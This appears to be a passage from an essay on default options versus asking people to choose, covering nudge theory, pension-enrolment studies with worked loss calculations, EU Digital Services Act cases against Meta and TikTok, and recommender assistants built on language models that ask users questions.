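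People who distrust employers and governments tend to favour required choice, because then nobody can steer the decision. Sunstein replies that choosing can be a burden. He quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who says that richer people have many decisions made for them, while poor people have to take responsibility for nearly everything. In later work, Sunstein adds that forcing a choice on someone who would rather not choose is itself paternalistic. He suggests "simplified active choosing", which asks people to choose but lets them take a default instead. The career tool could do this by asking its newcomer three questions and letting her skip them.

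### Rules of thumb

Sunstein's standard assumes that there is something each person would choose if she were informed and free of bias. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) doubts this. His example is Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse one night and regrets it the next morning. Economists who "purify" preferences would say that her true preference was to refuse. Hausman objects that policymakers can't know which preference is the true one. Like Sugden, he also doubts that a true preference always exists, since people often form their preferences only when they choose.

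Hausman still supports putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria, but he justifies it with generalisations about what is good for people: fruit is healthier than mousse, it is good to be healthier, and eating mousse has no other important benefit. These generalisations are not true of everyone, so they would be a poor basis for banning mousse, but they are enough to justify a nudge because anyone who wants mousse can still take it. He also gives up the "as judged by themselves" test, since people may be content whichever way they are nudged.

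Hausman's argument avoids guesswork about hidden preferences, but it works only where there is a rule that almost no one disputes. For example, it supports automatic enrolment because most people should save something for retirement. There is no similar rule that laboratory work is better for people than teaching, or that comedies are better than thrillers, so the argument gives little help with the choices that services most want to personalise.

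### When requiring a choice works better

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied an American financial company that had unintentionally required new employees to choose whether to join its pension plan. Until November 1997, they had to return a form within 30 days stating their choice. Only 5% failed to do so, probably because the form came in a packet with others that the law required. The company then switched to enrolment by telephone, and anyone who didn't call was not enrolled.

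Three months after starting work, employees who had been required to choose were 28 percentage points more likely to be in the plan than the later group. Their savings rates were already similar to those the later group took about thirty months to reach. This suggests that many people in the later group had wanted to save but put it off. A reminder alone may not be enough. At another company, 1,503 employees who had not enrolled received a survey about retirement saving. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3% enrolled within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't.

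Carroll and colleagues also built a model to work out when requiring a choice is best. Each employee has an ideal savings rate *s*, and the employer sets a default rate *d*. In every period that she stays at the default, she loses

L = κ(s − d)<sup>2</sup>

where κ sets the size of the loss. Leaving the default takes some effort, which varies from one period to the next, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet week. But employees also give too little weight to future costs, and so they wait too long.

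Suppose the effort varies evenly between 0.25 and 1.75, κ is 100, and employees count future costs at half their real value. If the employer requires a choice straight away, the average cost is 1 for everyone. With a default, solving the model gives these expected losses:

| Distance between default and ideal rate | Loss per period at the default | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 0.04 | 0.73 |
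| 5 percentage points | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 10 percentage points | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 20 percentage points | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The default is best for people whom it nearly suits. People for whom it is terrible opt out at once, so they do no worse than if they had been required to choose. Those in between suffer most, because the default hurts them but not enough to make them act. If employees gave future costs their full weight, nobody's expected loss would exceed 1.

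Requiring a choice is best when people differ widely and tend to procrastinate. If an employer personalises defaults but can estimate each person's ideal rate only roughly, whether to require a choice depends on how much people still differ within each group that shares a default. A careers service that sorts people by age and degree would leave very large differences within each group.

The model assumes that employees know what they need better than their employer does. Carroll and colleagues think this is reasonable for deciding how much to save, but not for deciding how to invest, because many people don't understand investing. They would require employees to choose how much to save, but set a default for how the money is invested. The career newcomer may be in a similar position. She knows whether she likes working with children, but she may not know which laboratories are hiring.

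### The cost of a wrong default

Some simple arithmetic shows how the stakes affect the choice between asking and assuming. Suppose a default suits 70% of people. Of the other 30%, half switch at a cost of 1, and half stay and lose 10. The average loss among people whom the default doesn't suit is 5.5, so the expected loss for a newcomer is

0.3 × 5.5 = 1.65

Asking her is better if it costs less than 1.65 and she gives a true answer.

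Now suppose that nobody can switch and that a wrong choice causes a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.3 × 100, or 30. The default suits as many people as before, but it is now worth spending up to 30 to get a true answer.

People sometimes answer wrongly, and a service may be able to improve its default. Suppose personalising the default makes it suit 90% of people, and half of the rest switch, as before. The burden of asking is 0.5, people answer correctly 95% of the time, and those who answer wrongly don't notice in time to switch.

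| | People can switch; staying with a wrong option costs 10 | Nobody can switch; a wrong option costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One default for everyone | 1.65 | 30 |
| Personalised default | 0.55 | 10 |
| Asking | 1.00 | 5.5 |

With these numbers, the service should use a personalised default for the reversible choice and ask about the irreversible one. For the irreversible choice, the personalised default would be as good as asking only if the burden of asking rose to 5, ten times what the table assumes.

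The first column also depends on the assumption that only people whom the default doesn't suit will leave it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, argue that people often leave a default without knowing enough to tell whether they should. Switching may take a single click, while finding out whether to switch may take a long session with a financial adviser, in the case of a pension, so people may leave on a guess. Around 60% of employees opted out of a pension default of no contributions, and a similar share opted out of a default of 3%. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think that much of this opting out was uninformed.

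If a tenth of the people whom the default suits leave it by mistake, each losing 1 by switching and 10 from the mistake, they add 0.07 × 11, or 0.77, to the expected loss of 1.65. Making it easy to switch therefore protects people less than it seems to, and a service can't assume that everyone who leaves a default was right to do so. Asking isn't necessarily better, because someone who knows too little to judge a default may also know too little to answer well.

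Most large choices fall somewhere between the two columns. The career newcomer can leave a laboratory after two years, but she can't get those years back, and retraining becomes harder as she gets older. If a tool's predictions about her are uncertain, it could lower the stakes by suggesting a month of work experience before a four-year degree. Similarly, doctors who can't ask a patient such as S have a reason to choose artificial feeding at first, because they can stop it next month but can't reverse a death. That reason isn't decisive, since S might have hated every additional month.

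### What the sum leaves out

An average does not show who bears the loss. The 15% of people who stay with an unsuitable default and lose 10 may be the same people each time, such as those with unusual tastes or little money. *Affording Choice*, Doerfler's review of Sunstein's book on the subject, discusses a system that automatically buys household goods when they run out. Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly liked the idea, but a nationally representative sample was much less keen. Sunstein suggests that young people may be more comfortable with such technology, while Doerfler suggests that the students were richer. Doerfler cites a finding that 47% of Americans could not cover an emergency expense of $400 without borrowing or selling something. The date of a $20 purchase may matter to them, so a default that saves other people time could leave them overdrawn.

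The sum also leaves out the value of choosing for oneself. An electoral system that automatically voted for whichever party a person supported last time, unless she objected, would save effort and make few mistakes. Sunstein thinks it would still be wrong, because voters are supposed to take part and think. Doerfler notes that one might say the same about choosing a romantic partner or a career, where deliberating may matter even if it doesn't make the choice more accurate.

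Doerfler thinks Sunstein concedes too much here. Many voters hardly think about the candidates, and people on dating sites sort through thousands of strangers by appearance. If people will choose carelessly anyway, he argues, a good default might do better. He is right that a careless choice is a poor example of self-government. But this seems a better reason to help people choose carefully than to choose for them, at least for decisions people make only a few times in their lives.

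He has a stronger reply to the worry that personalised defaults stop people from learning about new things. A film service can deliberately include some unfamiliar titles (he suggests 2% contemporary Scandinavian films), whereas people left to themselves often go back to what they know.

Finally, scoring a loss as 10 requires a measure of how well people's lives go, and theories of well-being disagree about what to measure. The person who fills in the table may also have a stake in the answer.

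### Who sets the default

Sunstein's case for personalised defaults depends on trusting whoever designs them. He expects competition to drive out many bad defaults, since customers will avoid a company that keeps setting them. But he admits this fails when the costs are hard to see. For example, a company might give customers a free hotel room and quietly enrol them in a programme that charges $15 a month. Sunstein himself once accepted a free three-month trial of several magazines and was still paying for them many years later, although he didn't like them.

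A more accurate profile could make this worse. A company that knows which customers never check their bills could give the expensive default only to them. Accuracy helps the newcomer only if the service uses it for her benefit. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* proposes a legal right that would require the largest platforms to respect users' interests, including their interest in developing and governing themselves, when deciding what their systems optimise.

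Consent is hard to arrange because two groups of people are involved. The people in the records agreed, at most, to a service using their data, and few would have thought about how that would affect strangers. The newcomer is affected by their data but can't withdraw it. She can reasonably control whether the service matches her to a group and whether it tells her which one.

Some inferences from a group can be unlawful even if people have agreed to them. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* reports on a Dutch case about job advertisements on Facebook, which Meta owns. The campaign group Global Witness paid to run real job advertisements with gender-neutral words and pictures, and found that Facebook showed them selectively to men or women. People who never see an advertisement can't opt out of the decision to hide it from them. According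 to a lawyer for the women's rights organisation that pursued the case, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights confirmed that Facebook's selective display was sex discrimination.

### The right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people some control over such inferences. Article 38 requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't personalise content from patterns in a person's data or behaviour (profiling). A small careers website would fall outside this requirement. Article 27 requires the choice between versions to be directly and easily accessible, and Article 25 forbids designs that manipulate users.

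The law requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling but lets them make the profiled feed the default. Much of the dispute has therefore been about how hard it is to leave that default. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram users could choose the feed without profiling, but the apps returned them to the profiled one when they moved to another section or reopened the app. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to preserve users' choices. The court reasoned that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and undermines their autonomy.

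Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, but about 4% of those users still had the old version in mid-March. An appeal court upheld the ruling that month and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now appeared to be complying with all of the court's orders. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

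Regulators are pursuing the same issue elsewhere. In *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán announced that it would examine whether the two platforms steer people away from the feed that doesn't use profiling. It can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover. According to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026), Meta asked a court in July to halt the inquiries. In March, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, helped bring a similar complaint against YouTube. The European Commission, the main enforcer for the largest platforms, has not issued official guidance on what an accessible choice should look like.

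The Commission has concentrated on harm. In November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough about "rabbit holes", in which watching videos about sadness or body image leads to more of the same. The finding, which TikTok can still contest, rests on the duties to assess and reduce risks in Articles 34 and 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

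The right to another feed under Article 38 helps people who know they want one and look for it, though Fabbri wonders how many will use it. The duty to reduce risks can also help people who never touch their settings. Neither frees a newcomer from inferences based on other people. A list of the most popular videos involves no profiling of her, but it is based entirely on other people's choices. In effect, Article 38 lets her ask the platform to treat her as a member of the general public instead of a narrower group.

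### Assistants that ask

Asking used to require someone to write the questions, and most people ignored them. A chatbot can ask follow-up questions in ordinary language at almost no cost to the company, which weakens one reason for using a default without asking. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, argue that today's recommenders depend on surveillance, concentrate power and weaken people's control over what they see, and propose using agents built on language models instead. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) adds that such a system can explain its inferences about a user, which is difficult with traditional recommenders.

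An earlier paper, *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), describes an "attention guardian" that would learn people's values by talking with them about those values. It could then recommend things "without relying on knowing what everyone else is up to". This is only partly true. The guardian would not need a record of other users' clicks, but it would still interpret a newcomer's words through patterns in other people's writing, as a model that imitates a patient does.

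Answering questions also takes her time. *iAgent* (2025) notes that users can't practically describe every feature they want in a product each time, and that recommendation agents commonly use records of past behaviour as their memory. A newcomer has no such records, so an assistant should ask her only questions whose answers could change its recommendation.

The invented scores for medicine and laboratory work show how to find such a question. Medicine scored 3 for free time and 9 for meaningful work, and the laboratory scored 8 and 6. If free time gets a share *w* of the weight, medicine is better when

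3w + 9(1 − w) > 8w + 6(1 − w)

which is true when *w* is below 37.5%. The assistant doesn't need to know exactly how much the newcomer values her evenings, only which side of that line she is on. A question about her favourite school subject might be pleasant to answer but would not affect this comparison.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) tests how well language models use such answers. In one task, a model receives a record of what a user has said about her preferences and estimates the probability that she would want to read a particular article. In another, it predicts when she would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The instructions for the article task tell the model to make its best guess if it is uncertain, so the scores measure how well it uses the answers it has, not whether it would detect that it needed another.

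Researchers would need a different test to measure whether a chatbot asks or assumes. They could give it two lines of biography and a question about careers, leaving out a fact that determines the right answer, and count how often it asks for that fact before naming an occupation. They would also need cases where nothing important is missing, to catch a chatbot that always asks, even when the question is unnecessary. They could then vary the stakes to see whether it asks more before recommending a medical degree than before recommending a film.

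Even a chatbot that passed could steer people through its questions, which are decided by the company that runs it. If it asks the career newcomer about salary first, she may give salary more weight than she otherwise would. She can partly protect herself by asking which of her answers led to its recommendation and what it would have suggested if she had answered differently.
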